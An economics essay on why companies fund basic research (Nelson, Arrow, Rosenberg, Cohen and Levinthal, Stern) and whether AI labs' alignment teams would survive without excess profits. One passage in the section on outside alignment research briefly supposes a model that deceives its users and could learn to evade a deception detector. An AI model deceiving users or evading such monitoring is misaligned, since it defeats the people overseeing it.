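# Why companies pay for basic research, and whether AI alignment teams could last without excess profits

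## Why a profit-seeking company would be expected to avoid basic research

Basic research is work done to gain new knowledge without a particular product in view. Governments pay for most of it. Companies pay for some, which economists have long found odd, because a company cannot keep most of the benefits for itself. One explanation is that these companies were rich enough not to mind. Another is that the research still helps the company that funds it, for example by making it easier to hire scientists or please a regulator.

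The same question now applies to AI labs, the companies (or divisions of companies) that train the most capable general AI models. Several of them employ alignment teams, whose main job is alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The teams publish much of it, so rivals can use it. If the labs fund it only because they have money to spare, they will stop when that money runs out.

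*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) uses the US National Science Foundation's definitions, under which basic research is study "without specific applications in mind" and applied research is study to meet "a specific, recognized need". Du Pont, the American chemical company, did both in creating nylon. Around 1930 the chemist Wallace Carothers was doing basic research there, studying very long molecules with no practical aim. His group then noticed that a rod dipped in the molten material and drawn out pulled a filament after it. The project became applied research when it turned to making a usable fibre. Development, the last stage, turned the fibre into nylon that a factory could make in bulk and sell.

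### The argument of Nelson and Arrow

Two economists connected with RAND, an American policy research institute, worked out why a firm should hesitate to pay for basic research. Richard Nelson published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959. Arrow (1962) gave a more general version of the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, where he treated invention as the production of information and examined how well a market handles information as a product.

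One reason for a company to avoid basic research is risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and in basic research the goal itself changes along the way. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. They recovered, and when he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, so he changed course to find out why. A business can insure against many risks, but hardly against failed research. Arrow pointed out that an insurer will not cover a building for more than its value, because the owner would then have a reason to burn it down. A laboratory insured against failure would have a similar reason not to try very hard. The firm therefore carries the risk itself, and many firms would rather not. The only solution Arrow saw within private business, which he called imperfect, was a large corporation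 that in effect insures itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue.

Even if the research succeeds, the firm still has to make money from the finding, and findings are hard to own. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. If the firm does sell it, the buyer can reproduce it at almost no cost and pass it on. Employees who leave take what they know with them, and a product built on a finding reveals part of it.

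Patents only partly help a firm profit from basic research. Arrow imagined a firm that discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the firm charge users of that metal. But another inventor could use the discovery to test chemically related metals and find a better one. In principle, he and the people who build on his work owe the first firm something, but no patent office could trace all these debts. Economists call the share of a finding's value that the firm can capture its appropriability, and the benefit that others get without paying a spillover.

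Because a finding costs little to copy, stronger ownership rights also don't fully solve the problem. Society benefits most from an existing finding when everyone who can use it does so for free, but then the firm that paid for it earns nothing, and any price that rewards the firm turns some users away.

These problems are worst for basic research, because its output is used only in other research. Arrow wrote that a finding's value for further research is much more conjectural than its value in production, so buyers are likely to underrate it. He concluded that basic research would probably be profitable for a firm only if it kept others from using the result, and that private firms would underinvest in research generally and in basic research most.

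This argument implies that firms will do less basic research than would be ideal, not that they will do none. A firm that captures a tenth of a finding's value will still pay for the research if that tenth covers the cost.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson still agreed with most of what he had written but corrected two of his premises. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but the courts turned out to allow a good deal of such patenting. He had also half believed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but by his later account most modern science belongs to fields such as oncology or computer science that exist to solve practical problems. Both corrections raise the share of the benefits that a firm can hope to capture from basic research. They make it less puzzling that companies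 pay for this research, but they don't fully explain it, since patents cover some scientific findings and leave many others free for anyone to use.

### Nelson's exception: the diversified firm

The 1959 paper made an exception for firms that make many kinds of product. Such a firm does not need to know where a line of research will lead, because "whatever direction the path of research may take" the result will probably fit something it sells. Du Pont was in this position with Carothers. His field of chemistry was new, and the company thought that a breakthrough anywhere in it would probably be worth having. On this view, the benefit depends on the breadth of the firm's technology, so even a huge company with one product gains little from a discovery useful in another industry.

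Akcigit and colleagues tested this using 13,708 yearly observations of French firms from 2000 to 2006. They compared each firm's ratio of basic to applied research spending with the number of industries in which it was active. They estimated that one more industry was associated with a rise of about three percentage points in the ratio, half as much again as the average ratio among firms in a single industry. After allowing for differences between industries, they found no clear relation between a firm's number of employees and the ratio.

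Firms that are good at basic research might expand into new industries because of it, so the research could cause the breadth rather than result from it. To address this, the economists used differences in breadth that came from French politics. In the early 1980s, François Mitterrand's government nationalised companies on a large scale and merged often unrelated firms into conglomerates. Firms with state shareholders in the mid-1980s were still active in more industries twenty years later, for reasons that had little to do with their science. When the estimate relied only on this source of breadth, the effect more than doubled. The method assumes that past state ownership did not change research habits in some other way. Nobody can prove this, but the result held when the economists allowed for public subsidies and links with universities.

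Operating in several industries lets a firm capture only part of the benefit that its basic research in one industry brings to others. In the economic model fitted to these data, the firm that paid for the research still does not capture 68 per cent of that benefit.

### Patronage or function

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, Rosenberg (1990) asked why companies fund basic research themselves, and economists still frame the puzzle this way. Rosenberg noted that the US federal government then supplied about two-thirds of the country's money for basic research. The case for public funding was well known, so private funding was the part that needed explaining.

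One answer is that companies fund basic research as patronage. Some firms earn excess profit, meaning profit above what is needed to keep capital in the business, usually because they have market power, which means they have few rivals and so some freedom to set prices. Their managers can afford to support science for its prestige, out of curiosity or from a sense of public duty, without losing business to competitors. If this is right, these firms spend profits on research that contributes little to their earnings.

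Rosenberg's own answers were functional, meaning that the research benefits the firm whether or not it has money to spare. AcaWiki, a wiki of academic paper summaries, lists the main ones. Basic research can be an ordinary investment with a very long horizon. Some of it happens by accident, when people working on an applied problem discover something fundamental. A firm may have to take part in research to stay in touch with the scientists who do it, and the skill it builds this way is called absorptive capacity. Research can also show a government buyer that the firm is competent. Rosenberg also pointed to Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who did Nobel-winning astrophysics at Bell Labs because the subject was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites.

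It is hard to tell patronage from function in the record because the same firms fit both explanations. ITIF (2021), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, cites a finding that firms in concentrated industries publish 3.5 times as much scientific research as firms in competitive ones. This could be patronage, but ITIF interprets it as function: in a concentrated industry, fewer rivals can free-ride on a firm's research, so the firm keeps more of its value. Between 1900 and 1940, the American companies that invested in science were large, diversified and in concentrated industries, which again fits both explanations. They were also more likely to start investing in fields where American universities were weak. This favours function, since a patron would have no special reason to support subjects that universities neglected.

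Arrow showed that market power does not by itself give a firm more incentive to invent. He considered a cost-saving invention, assuming that the inventor can charge for its use. Suppose a monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ afterwards. If the saving is large enough, an outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry can collect all of P′. The monopolist already has P, so it gains only P′ − P. If the saving is smaller, the outside inventor collects it on everything a competitive industry sells, while the monopolist gains it on a smaller output, so the monopolist again has less to gain. Arrow allowed that the monopolist's only advantage is that it may keep more of the value of what it discovers. So when monopolists do more research than other firms, either they capture more of its value or they have money to spend, and we cannot tell which from their profit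 figures.

Arrow observed that industry finances itself mostly from internal funds, because outsiders are reluctant to take on risks they cannot judge. A firm may therefore need spare profits to carry out even research that would be profitable. Research that is useful to the firm then stops when those profits run out.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2019), in a paper also called *Back to Basics*, come closer to separating the two. They matched 800,000 scientific papers published by 4,090 American firms from 1980 to 2015 with the patents that cited them. Firms published more when their own inventions drew on the work and less when rivals' inventions did. A firm that funded science without caring about returns should not behave like this. A firm whose rivals profit from its science may also have less money to spend on research, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that many companies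 respond to what research is worth to them.

### When research outlives excess profits

A company that loses its excess profits will keep funding a research activity if three conditions hold. The benefit to the company must exceed the cost for the last dollar spent, not just on average. The company must be unable to buy the same benefit for less elsewhere. And managers must be able to see the benefit, because otherwise they will cut the research.

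Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a finding worth $100 million to everyone who could use it. Its expected value is $20 million, so society should want it done. A company with one product line might capture 30 per cent of that, or $6 million, for an expected loss of $4 million. It would fund the project only if it were willing to accept that loss. A company with ten product lines might capture 60 per cent, or $12 million, for an expected gain of $2 million. While both companies have excess profits, both can fund the project, and an outsider can't tell which one expects to gain from it. If those profits disappeared, the first company would drop the project, while the second would still have reason to keep it.

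The second company may still shrink its laboratory, for any of three reasons. First, it might run another $10 million project from which it expects only $9 million. The two projects together would return $21 million for $20 million, so the laboratory would be profitable on average, but the company would do better without the additional project. Second, a university might offer the first project's finding for $4 million. The company would then save $6 million by closing its own laboratory, even though the research was worth more than it cost. Third, $7 million of the first project's $12 million return might appear as lower costs in divisions that don't know about the laboratory. Managers would then see $5 million of benefit against $10 million of cost and cut the research.

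American companies have faced versions of the last two situations. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that basic and applied research together fell from 28 per cent of corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015. Over the same decades, universities and start-ups offered more inventions for sale, and corporate patents came to cite fewer of the company's own papers and more by outsiders. Managers also lost faith in corporate research, as Xerox, which failed to profit from inventions made at its Palo Alto laboratory, replaced Du Pont as the example people had in mind. Buying inventions elsewhere has limits, though. Coughter, summarising work on listed American companies, reports that firms close to the technological frontier, in fields such as artificial intelligence, are more likely to keep up their own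 research even where public investment is large.

### Who pays at an AI lab

In late 2026, AI labs have two main sources of money. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies with large advertising profits, which can cover any costs that the lab's own revenue does not. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so they rely on investment and on fast-growing revenue from subscribers and business customers.

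Fast revenue growth is weak evidence of excess profit. A lab can report an operating profit, meaning its sales exceed its running costs, and still spend more cash than it takes in, because it pays for chips and data centres years before they earn anything. Even a lab that has an operating profit and takes in more cash than it spends has no excess profit until it has also given its investors the return they could have had elsewhere.

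At Google or Meta, then, a parent company with profits to spare pays for the alignment team, as in the traditional account of corporate research. At a loss-making lab, investors cover the gap between what the lab earns and what it spends, including the alignment team's salaries. Some investors may want that team for its own sake or think it makes the company worth more. Others may not look at that part of the budget while the value of their shares is rising. For such a lab, the equivalent of losing excess profits is a funding round that fails, or one that brings in investors who examine the budget line by line.

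## Learning from science done elsewhere

Most of the science a company could use comes from universities, government laboratories and rivals. Their papers cost little or nothing to obtain, but someone at the company has to understand them, judge which ones matter and turn them into something it can use. This skill is called absorptive capacity. If a firm builds it mainly by doing its own research, the firm has a reason to fund research even when rivals can read everything it finds.

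### Research as a way of learning

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal put this idea into an economic model in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They assumed that research gives a firm two things, new findings and a better ability to use findings made elsewhere. A firm's useful knowledge is then its own research plus a fraction of the outside knowledge within reach, and that fraction rises with its own research:

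z = x + γ(x) × (βX + T)

- z is the firm's useful knowledge.
- x is its own research.
- X is its rivals' research.
- β is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
- γ(x) is the fraction of available outside knowledge that the firm can absorb. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with x.

All symbols except z and T come from *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007), which restates the model and criticises parts of it.

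In this model, spillovers can encourage research as well as discourage it, whereas in Nelson and Arrow's argument they only discourage it. Suppose a company already spends $10 million a year on research and is considering spending another $10 million. The extra research would produce findings worth $8 million to the company, so the findings alone would not justify the spending.

Now suppose the company would gain $80 million if it could use all of its rivals' research, and half of that research leaks. With its present staff, the company can absorb a fifth of the $40 million that leaks, or $8 million. With the larger laboratory, it could absorb two-fifths, or $16 million. Half of its own extra findings would leak too, and rivals who used them would take $2 million of its profit. The extra research would therefore bring in $8 million from the company's own findings and another $8 million from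 its rivals', minus the $2 million. That is a gain of $14 million for a cost of $10 million, so the company does more research than it would if nothing leaked in either direction.

This works only if outside findings are hard to use. If anyone could use them without special knowledge, the larger laboratory would absorb no more than the smaller one, and the extra research would bring in only $6 million. The result also depends on how closely the companies compete. If leaked findings lost the company $7 million instead of $2 million, the total return would be $9 million, again less than the research cost.

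Even where spillovers raise research spending, firms may still do less research than society would want, because the increase is relative to a world without spillovers, as Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Leahy and Neary criticized Cohen and Levinthal's formula for two reasons. First, the fraction of outside research a firm absorbs depends only on its own research, regardless of how much outside research there is to follow. Second, the formula assumes that a firm's own research always matters more for learning when outside knowledge is harder to absorb. They noted that this cannot hold at the extreme, because more research will not help if nobody can absorb the knowledge. A firm's own research is most useful for learning when outside work is difficult but not impossible to use.

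Doing research can help a company learn from science done elsewhere, even if its own projects produce nothing it can sell. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) suggested that some firms do basic research mainly for the background knowledge, which lets them exploit outside science quickly or catch up when a competitor makes a major advance. Good universities should affect these firms differently from companies that do research to invent. Once a university publishes a finding, a company that wanted it for an invention can stop looking for it, whereas a company that does research to learn has more to learn from.

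Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. Research managers had rated, in a separate survey, how relevant eleven sciences were to progress in their industry, on a seven-point scale. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because university physicists do not choose their problems to suit the firm. If firms do research partly to learn, relevance should raise their research spending more for a basic science than for an applied one. In one estimate, research spending rose by 0.19 per cent of sales for each additional point of relevance of a basic science, and fell by 0.08 per cent of sales for each additional point of an applied science.

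Computer science was an exception, because it counted as applied but firms responded to it much as they did to some of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because the field moved so fast that firms needed a larger staff to keep up. They also found that chemical and electrical equipment firms spent more on research where more of it leaked to rivals, although this result was not quite significant at the usual level under one of their statistical methods. All these findings support the idea that firms spend money to learn, but the figures combine research and development, so they do not show how much of that money went to basic research.

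### Being first to use public science

Competition should remove most of the profit from using a finding that every company can read, but a company that understands the finding before its rivals do may still profit. In the 1970s a University of Chicago professor named Goldwasser purified erythropoietin (EPO), which stimulates red blood cell production. He published in 1977, so rival companies could read his work, but he also gave purified samples to Amgen, an American biotechnology company. Amgen's scientists had the expertise to use the samples to study the structure of EPO and identify the relevant genes. The company then made EPO by genetic engineering before its rivals and obtained the patents behind its later commercial success.

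In *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi looked for the same pattern in 860,107 patents granted to 4,426 listed American companies between 1980 and 2010. They estimated each patent's value from the rise in the company's share price when the patent was granted. Patents that cited scientific papers were worth only about 4 per cent more than those that did not. Among patents from the same company, the difference was about two-thirds smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet later inventors cited the science-based patents about 20 per cent more often, which suggests that science made the inventions better without making them much more profitable.

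Companies did better when they were the first to cite a paper in a patent. The value of using science fell as more firms patented in the same field, but only half as fast for first users. Their patents were also broader, with about 6 per cent more independent claims (the separate statements of what a patent covers). Companies that published more science were more likely to be first. Doubling a company's publication stock (its accumulated papers, discounted with age) went with a 13 per cent higher chance that a patent would be the first to cite some paper. Patents that cited work from a conference where the company had presented were also about 12 per cent more likely to be first.

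These are correlations, and a company that had decided to enter a field early for some other reason would probably both publish and patent there early. The advantage of being first also did not show up in drugs, Amgen's industry. The history of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, suggests why. In the 1970s two scientists at the University of Texas, Brown and Goldstein, worked out how the body makes cholesterol. Merck then isolated lovastatin, the first statin that worked in humans, partly because its scientists already knew one of the key chemicals in the process. After lovastatin went on sale in 1987, Parke-Davis studied its structure and made a more potent drug, atorvastatin. Parke-Davis needed good chemists, but it did not have to judge whether the Texas discovery would lead to a drug, because Merck had already shown that it did.

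### When universities had less to offer

American companies tended to start doing research where universities were weak. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that corporate research in the 1920s compensated for this weakness rather than complementing university work. This suggests that companies did not do research mainly to absorb university science, since they would then have started where universities were strong.

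An earlier working-paper version, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2022), gives more detail and covers 466 firms between 1926 and 1940. American universities could then offer little help with electronics. No leading university produced more than two doctorates a year in electrical engineering until the 1930s. Universities also had little money. Du Pont's research budget was $5.5 million in 1930, while the University of Chicago, the biggest spender among universities, spent under $2.6 million in 1929.

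General Electric (GE) had used trial and error to look for a way to stop its light bulbs from blackening. Its chemist Irving Langmuir discovered that tungsten was evaporating from the hot filament, and that even a perfect vacuum would not make the bulb last much longer. He filled the bulb with inert gas instead. GE paid for this research because it needed an answer that American universities could not provide.

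This counts against absorptive capacity as a general explanation of corporate research, though perhaps less than it seems. The economists judged American universities to be weak in a field when Europeans wrote a large share of the field's papers. In such a field, an American company could learn little at home but a good deal from Europe. Langmuir, for example, had earned his doctorate at Göttingen in Germany. So some of these companies may have been absorbing European science and doing work in their own laboratories that American universities could not yet do. The working paper also describes its results as associations, because nothing in the data varied the strength of universities independently of what companies needed.

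The telephone company AT&T bought an outside invention and then needed scientists to make it work. In 1913 it acquired rights to the Audion, an electronic valve invented by Lee De Forest that could detect radio signals. The valve was unreliable and De Forest did not understand how it worked, so AT&T was trying to fill a gap in the science as well as improve the device. A team of twenty-five AT&T researchers spent two years improving it, and by 1915 the company was using it to amplify calls between New York and San Francisco.

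Westinghouse, GE's smaller rival, had less need for a laboratory of its own. Under a 1911 antitrust settlement, GE licensed its lamp patents to Westinghouse, and the two companies had to share technical information. According to Arora and colleagues, this reduced Westinghouse's incentive to do lamp research. This fits the formula, because a company that receives knowledge in a usable form needs little research of its own to absorb it.

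### Buying inventions instead of absorbing science

After the Second World War, learning from outsiders became a more common reason for corporate research. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to sort companies between 1945 and 1980 into three groups. Leaders, a small fraction of the total, worked at the frontier of science and aimed for breakthrough inventions. They also had more market power than the others and benefited from government procurement contracts. Absorbers did research mainly to take in outside discoveries and use them in their own inventions. Followers made incremental improvements with older science. Cohen and Levinthal's theory therefore describes the Absorbers well, but not the Leaders.

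The Absorbers' laboratories became less necessary when universities and start-ups began to commercialise academic discoveries. Suppose a biologist publishes evidence that blocking a certain protein slows a disease. A drug company would need its own scientists to turn that paper into a drug. But if the biologist founds a start-up that develops the drug, the company can buy the start-up and needs only enough expertise to judge it.

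Arora, Cohen and Cunningham (2018), in *Inventive Capabilities in the Division of Innovative Labor*, distinguish outside inventions from outside knowledge. For a company that can invent for itself, outside inventions are a substitute for its own research. Outside knowledge is an input to that research, and they argue that it is worth more to a company able to invent. Better universities can therefore lead a company to do more research if they offer it papers, or less if they offer it finished inventions.

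Start-ups did not replace everything the laboratories had done. Arora and Belenzon argue that university knowledge often comes in a form that companies cannot readily turn into products, and that corporate laboratories had combined several disciplines on a scale that small firms and university licensing offices could not match. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science* (2025), Arora, Belenzon and two colleagues report that patents now draw less on novel science, and that the drop correlates with large firms' withdrawal from research. Society may have lost something when the Absorbers' laboratories closed, but that loss would not have made closing a laboratory unprofitable for the company that owned it.

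### When outsiders build on a company's papers

A company can also add to the outside knowledge it draws on by publishing findings that other scientists develop further. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) examines papers by listed American firms from 1990 to 2012. Firms later cited only 7 per cent of their own papers in their patents. For another 33 per cent, outsiders built on the paper and the firm's patents then cited the outsiders' work. Counting only direct citations would therefore miss most of the connection between a company's science and its inventions.

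In 1986 two IBM researchers, Müller and Bednorz, discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than scientists had thought possible. IBM cited their paper in sixteen patents, worth an estimated $146 million. Researchers outside IBM cited it in 6,166 papers, and 563 more IBM patents cited that later work. Shvadron estimates that those 563 patents were worth $1.9 billion. Not all of that value came from publishing the paper, because a patent can cite a paper without depending on it, and IBM might have made some of these inventions anyway.

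A promising finding attracts both outside scientists and more money from the company, so it is hard to tell whether the outside work causes any benefit to the firm. Shvadron used the way journals group papers into issues, which is close to random. A paper that happens to appear beside one by a famous scientist gets more attention, and so more follow-on research, though it is no better. He measured the fame of the other authors in an issue by their H-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. He then used only the differences in follow-on research that came from those authors' fame.

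Firms whose papers attracted more follow-on research for this reason went on to publish and patent more, and they hired and collaborated more with academics. They also kept more of their scientists, even though well-known papers draw other employers' attention to their authors. Shvadron suggests that the follow-on research makes these scientists more productive and shows managers how good they are, so the firm tries harder to keep them. He cites a former employee of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, who wrote that Google for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work.

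The method assumes that famous neighbours in a journal affect the firm only by drawing attention to its paper. It works best for years when scientists still read whole journal issues, so it is a weaker guide to AI, where researchers mostly find papers online. The benefits were larger in new fields, in fields with plenty of government funding, and for firms with their own research capabilities and intellectual property. A company that publishes and then closes its laboratory would therefore probably gain less from what outsiders do with its papers.

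### Using outside alignment research

Much of the alignment research available to any one AI lab is done elsewhere. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes do some of it, and rival labs do a good deal. Even if four labs of equal size did all the world's alignment research, three-quarters of it would be done outside each lab. The labs publish much of their alignment work, so β in the formula is fairly high.

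Much less of the alignment research done elsewhere may be useful to a given AI lab. Outside researchers usually lack the computing power to train the largest models and cannot examine a lab's unreleased ones. They often work on smaller models that anyone can download, and their results may not carry over to the lab's larger models.

Some outside findings are nevertheless easy to use. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Meta used it in training its Llama 3 models the following year. Even without an alignment team, engineers who already train models can follow such a paper and check whether people prefer the new model's answers.

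Other findings are much harder to use. Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting, from a model's internal calculations, when it is deceiving its users, and has tested the method on a small model. A lab would need to know whether it works on a model many times larger, how often it raises false alarms, and whether further training would teach the model to evade it. To find out, someone has to run experiments on the lab's own model, which is itself alignment research.

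Cohen and Levinthal's reasons why learning takes research apply to AI alignment. Their theory implies that a firm's own research matters more when a field is complex and fast-moving, when outsiders do not tailor their work to the firm's needs, and when much of the know-how is not written down. But while a chemical company that closed its laboratory might have no chemists left, an AI lab without an alignment team would still employ many machine-learning researchers, who could understand most alignment papers and run many of the experiments. If the lab's only reason for having an alignment team were to learn from outside research, the team would be worth only what it added to those researchers' ability to do so.

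A lab might try to get by with a few people who read the literature and tell everyone else what matters. Cohen and Levinthal called such people gatekeepers and doubted that they would be enough in a field that changes fast and unpredictably, because it is unclear who in the firm needs which piece of news. The people receiving the news also need enough background to understand it. Staff at an AI lab mostly have it, so gatekeepers are more useful there than at a company whose engineers know little of the science. However, some methods need testing, and readers without time or computing power cannot test them.

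Suppose, using invented numbers, that outside alignment research would be worth $50 million a year to a lab that could use all of it. Five people who read and run small tests cost $5 million a year and let the lab use 40 per cent of the research, worth $20 million. A team of thirty costs $30 million and raises this to 60 per cent, worth $30 million. The extra twenty-five people cost $25 million and add $10 million through learning, so the lab should keep them only if their own findings are worth at least $15 million. If the outside research were worth $200 million, they would add $40 million and pay for themselves through learning alone. A lab that depends on learning to justify a large team needs either a lot of valuable outside work or a team that greatly improves its use of that work.

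A lab could also copy Parke-Davis and wait until a rival has shown that a method works. In the patent study, part of the advantage of being first came from broader patents, and a lab gets no such advantage from a method it leaves everyone free to use. It therefore loses less by waiting than a company racing to patent would. The main drawback is that the lab's models may fail in the meantime in ways the method would have prevented. The lab would still need people who could adapt the method to its models.

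Cutting the team too far would make the mistake harder to correct later. Cohen and Levinthal wrote that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field risks "lockout", in which it no longer recognises the developments that should change its mind, and catching up becomes more expensive the longer it waits. Hiring experts later helps only slowly, because they first have to learn how the firm works. A lab with many machine-learning researchers faces less of this risk than most companies. But if none of them followed alignment research closely, its managers would have trouble judging when the lab needed a team again.

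## Hiring and keeping scientists

Many scientists prefer employers that let them publish, and some accept lower pay to work for them. Economists call this pay gap a compensating wage difference. Similarly, night work often pays more than day work because employers have to make up for the unpopular hours. If a company saves enough on salaries by letting its scientists publish, it has a reason to fund publishable research even though rivals can read the results.

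The preference behind this is known as a taste for science, and it includes choosing one's own problems as well as publishing the answers. Scientists earn their colleagues' respect by being first with a discovery, which they can only claim by making it public. A scientist at a secretive company gives up that credit and may also find it harder to get another job.

### Comparing offers to the same person

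This discount is hard to see in a comparison of different people's salaries. Suppose a company that forbids publishing offers a strong biologist $100,000, and one that allows it offers $80,000. A weaker biologist has similar offers of $60,000 and $48,000. If the strong one chooses to publish and the weaker one does not, a salary survey will show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more, even though publishing means a 20 per cent pay cut for either of them.

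Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists with doctorates, many of them finishing temporary research posts, before they started their new jobs. Sixty-six had more than one research job offer. They had 166 offers in total, and he had salaries for 123 of them. When he compared offers across different people, permission to publish made no clear difference to pay. When he added researcher fixed effects, so that each person's offers were compared only with each other, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25 per cent less.

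The discount reflects two opposing effects. Scientists accept lower pay because they want to publish. But a company whose scientists publish may also learn of outside discoveries sooner, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory suggests, and may share some of the gains with its staff through higher pay. A net discount means the first effect was larger, at least for these biologists.

The size of the discount is much less certain than its direction. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount fell to roughly 14 per cent and was only marginally significant. About nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the estimates depend on around ten offers that did not. Those jobs may have paid more for reasons the survey did not measure. The study also covered only biologists, who may care more about publishing than other scientists.

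### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

An average discount can hide large differences between people. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so without extra pay. Harvard Business Review (2015), summarising research by Sauermann and Roach, reported that the median scientist wanted 18 per cent more pay to accept a job without publishing, while 24 per cent wanted nothing extra. The answers concerned hypothetical jobs, and people may choose differently when the offers are real.

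Companies also recruit from a self-selected group of scientists. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. A company that wants to keep its research secret can try to avoid paying extra by hiring these people.

The scientists who care least about publishing may not be the best ones. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay even where publishing was allowed. So a company that lets its staff publish can expect to pay excellent scientists less than it would have to pay them not to publish, but still more than it pays other scientists.

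Stern may have found a discount because secretive companies want the ablest scientists, who care most about publishing. Otherwise, if a quarter of scientists don't care about publishing and only a tenth of jobs forbid it, these companies should be able to fill those jobs without paying extra. This explanation is tentative because the two surveys covered different people more than a decade apart.

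Scientists' reasons for publishing also affect how long the saving lasts. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, point out that a scientist who publishes to advance science may accept lower pay indefinitely, while one who publishes to build a reputation may later ask for a raise or leave for a better-paid job. Letting the second kind of scientist publish helps them attract other offers.

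### Publication as part of the pay bargain

In *Contracting over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (2010), the economists Joshua Gans, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern treated publication as something a scientist and a company bargain over. For example, if publishing is worth $40,000 a year to a scientist and would cost the company $30,000 in lost advantage over rivals, both do better if the company allows it and pays between $30,000 and $40,000 less than it would if it required secrecy. If publishing would cost the company $60,000, both do better with secrecy and a higher salary.

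A company with a patent can let its scientists publish a finding and still stop rivals from selling products based on it. Stronger patents may therefore lead to more publishing. But if a company protects its methods mainly by keeping them secret, a paper that describes them gives away the company's advantage.

The company also loses some of its scientists' time. Suppose it employs twenty scientists who would each earn $500,000 if they could not publish, for a total of $10 million. If it lets them publish, they spend a fifth of their time on work that is useful only to outsiders, such as extra experiments for reviewers, writing papers and attending conferences. If their time is worth what the company pays for it, this costs $2 million a year, so the company breaks even if salaries fall by 20 per cent. The estimates above give different answers about whether they would fall that far:

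| Source of the estimate | Pay discount | Saved on salaries | Gain or loss after lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, all offers | 25% | $2.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Stern, without academic jobs | 14% | $1.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| Median scientist in Harvard Business Review | 15% | $1.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Scientists who don't care about publishing | 0% | $0 | −$2 million |

The third discount is 15 per cent rather than 18 because a scientist who wants 18 per cent more pay to give up publishing will accept about 15 per cent less to keep publishing.

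To break even, the company needs a discount equal to the share of time lost, multiplied by the ratio of the value of a scientist's time to their pay. If scientists lose a fifth of their time and that time is worth twice their pay, the discount has to be 40 per cent, which is more than any of these estimates. If they lose only a twentieth, it has to be 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if their time is worth twice their pay. The wage discount can therefore pay for writing up research that a company already wants, but it is unlikely to pay for a large research programme that the company has no other use for.

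Stern made a more favourable calculation. If scientists cost 20 per cent less and salaries make up two-thirds of research spending, a company can hire nearly 15 per cent more scientists on the same budget. But he assumed that taking part in open science required no extra spending.

### The rise of publishing at AI companies

In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and interest in the method grew quickly. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Using conferences outside AI as a comparison, they estimated that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they would have without the breakthrough. Other companies were cutting back on research in the same period.

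These firms had plenty of money for salaries. Ahmed and Wahed cite reports of AI scientists earning millions of dollars a year, and a study that counted 180 professors who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. The firms offered both high pay and permission to publish, as the survey of doctoral candidates would suggest for very able scientists. They also offered computing power and data that universities lacked, so we can't tell from the number of papers how much permission to publish helped with hiring.

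Apple provides clearer evidence, because it had long kept its research secret. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, its director of AI research, announced that its researchers could publish. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), he said the change was meant to attract and keep the best people in AI. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, explained that scientists' careers depend on their intellectual impact, so they expect to publish. Apple had plenty of money and could have tried to pay people more to stay silent, but it relaxed its secrecy instead.

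### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

By 2025 Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists there told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. That 2017 paper by Google researchers introduced the design that OpenAI later used in its GPT models.

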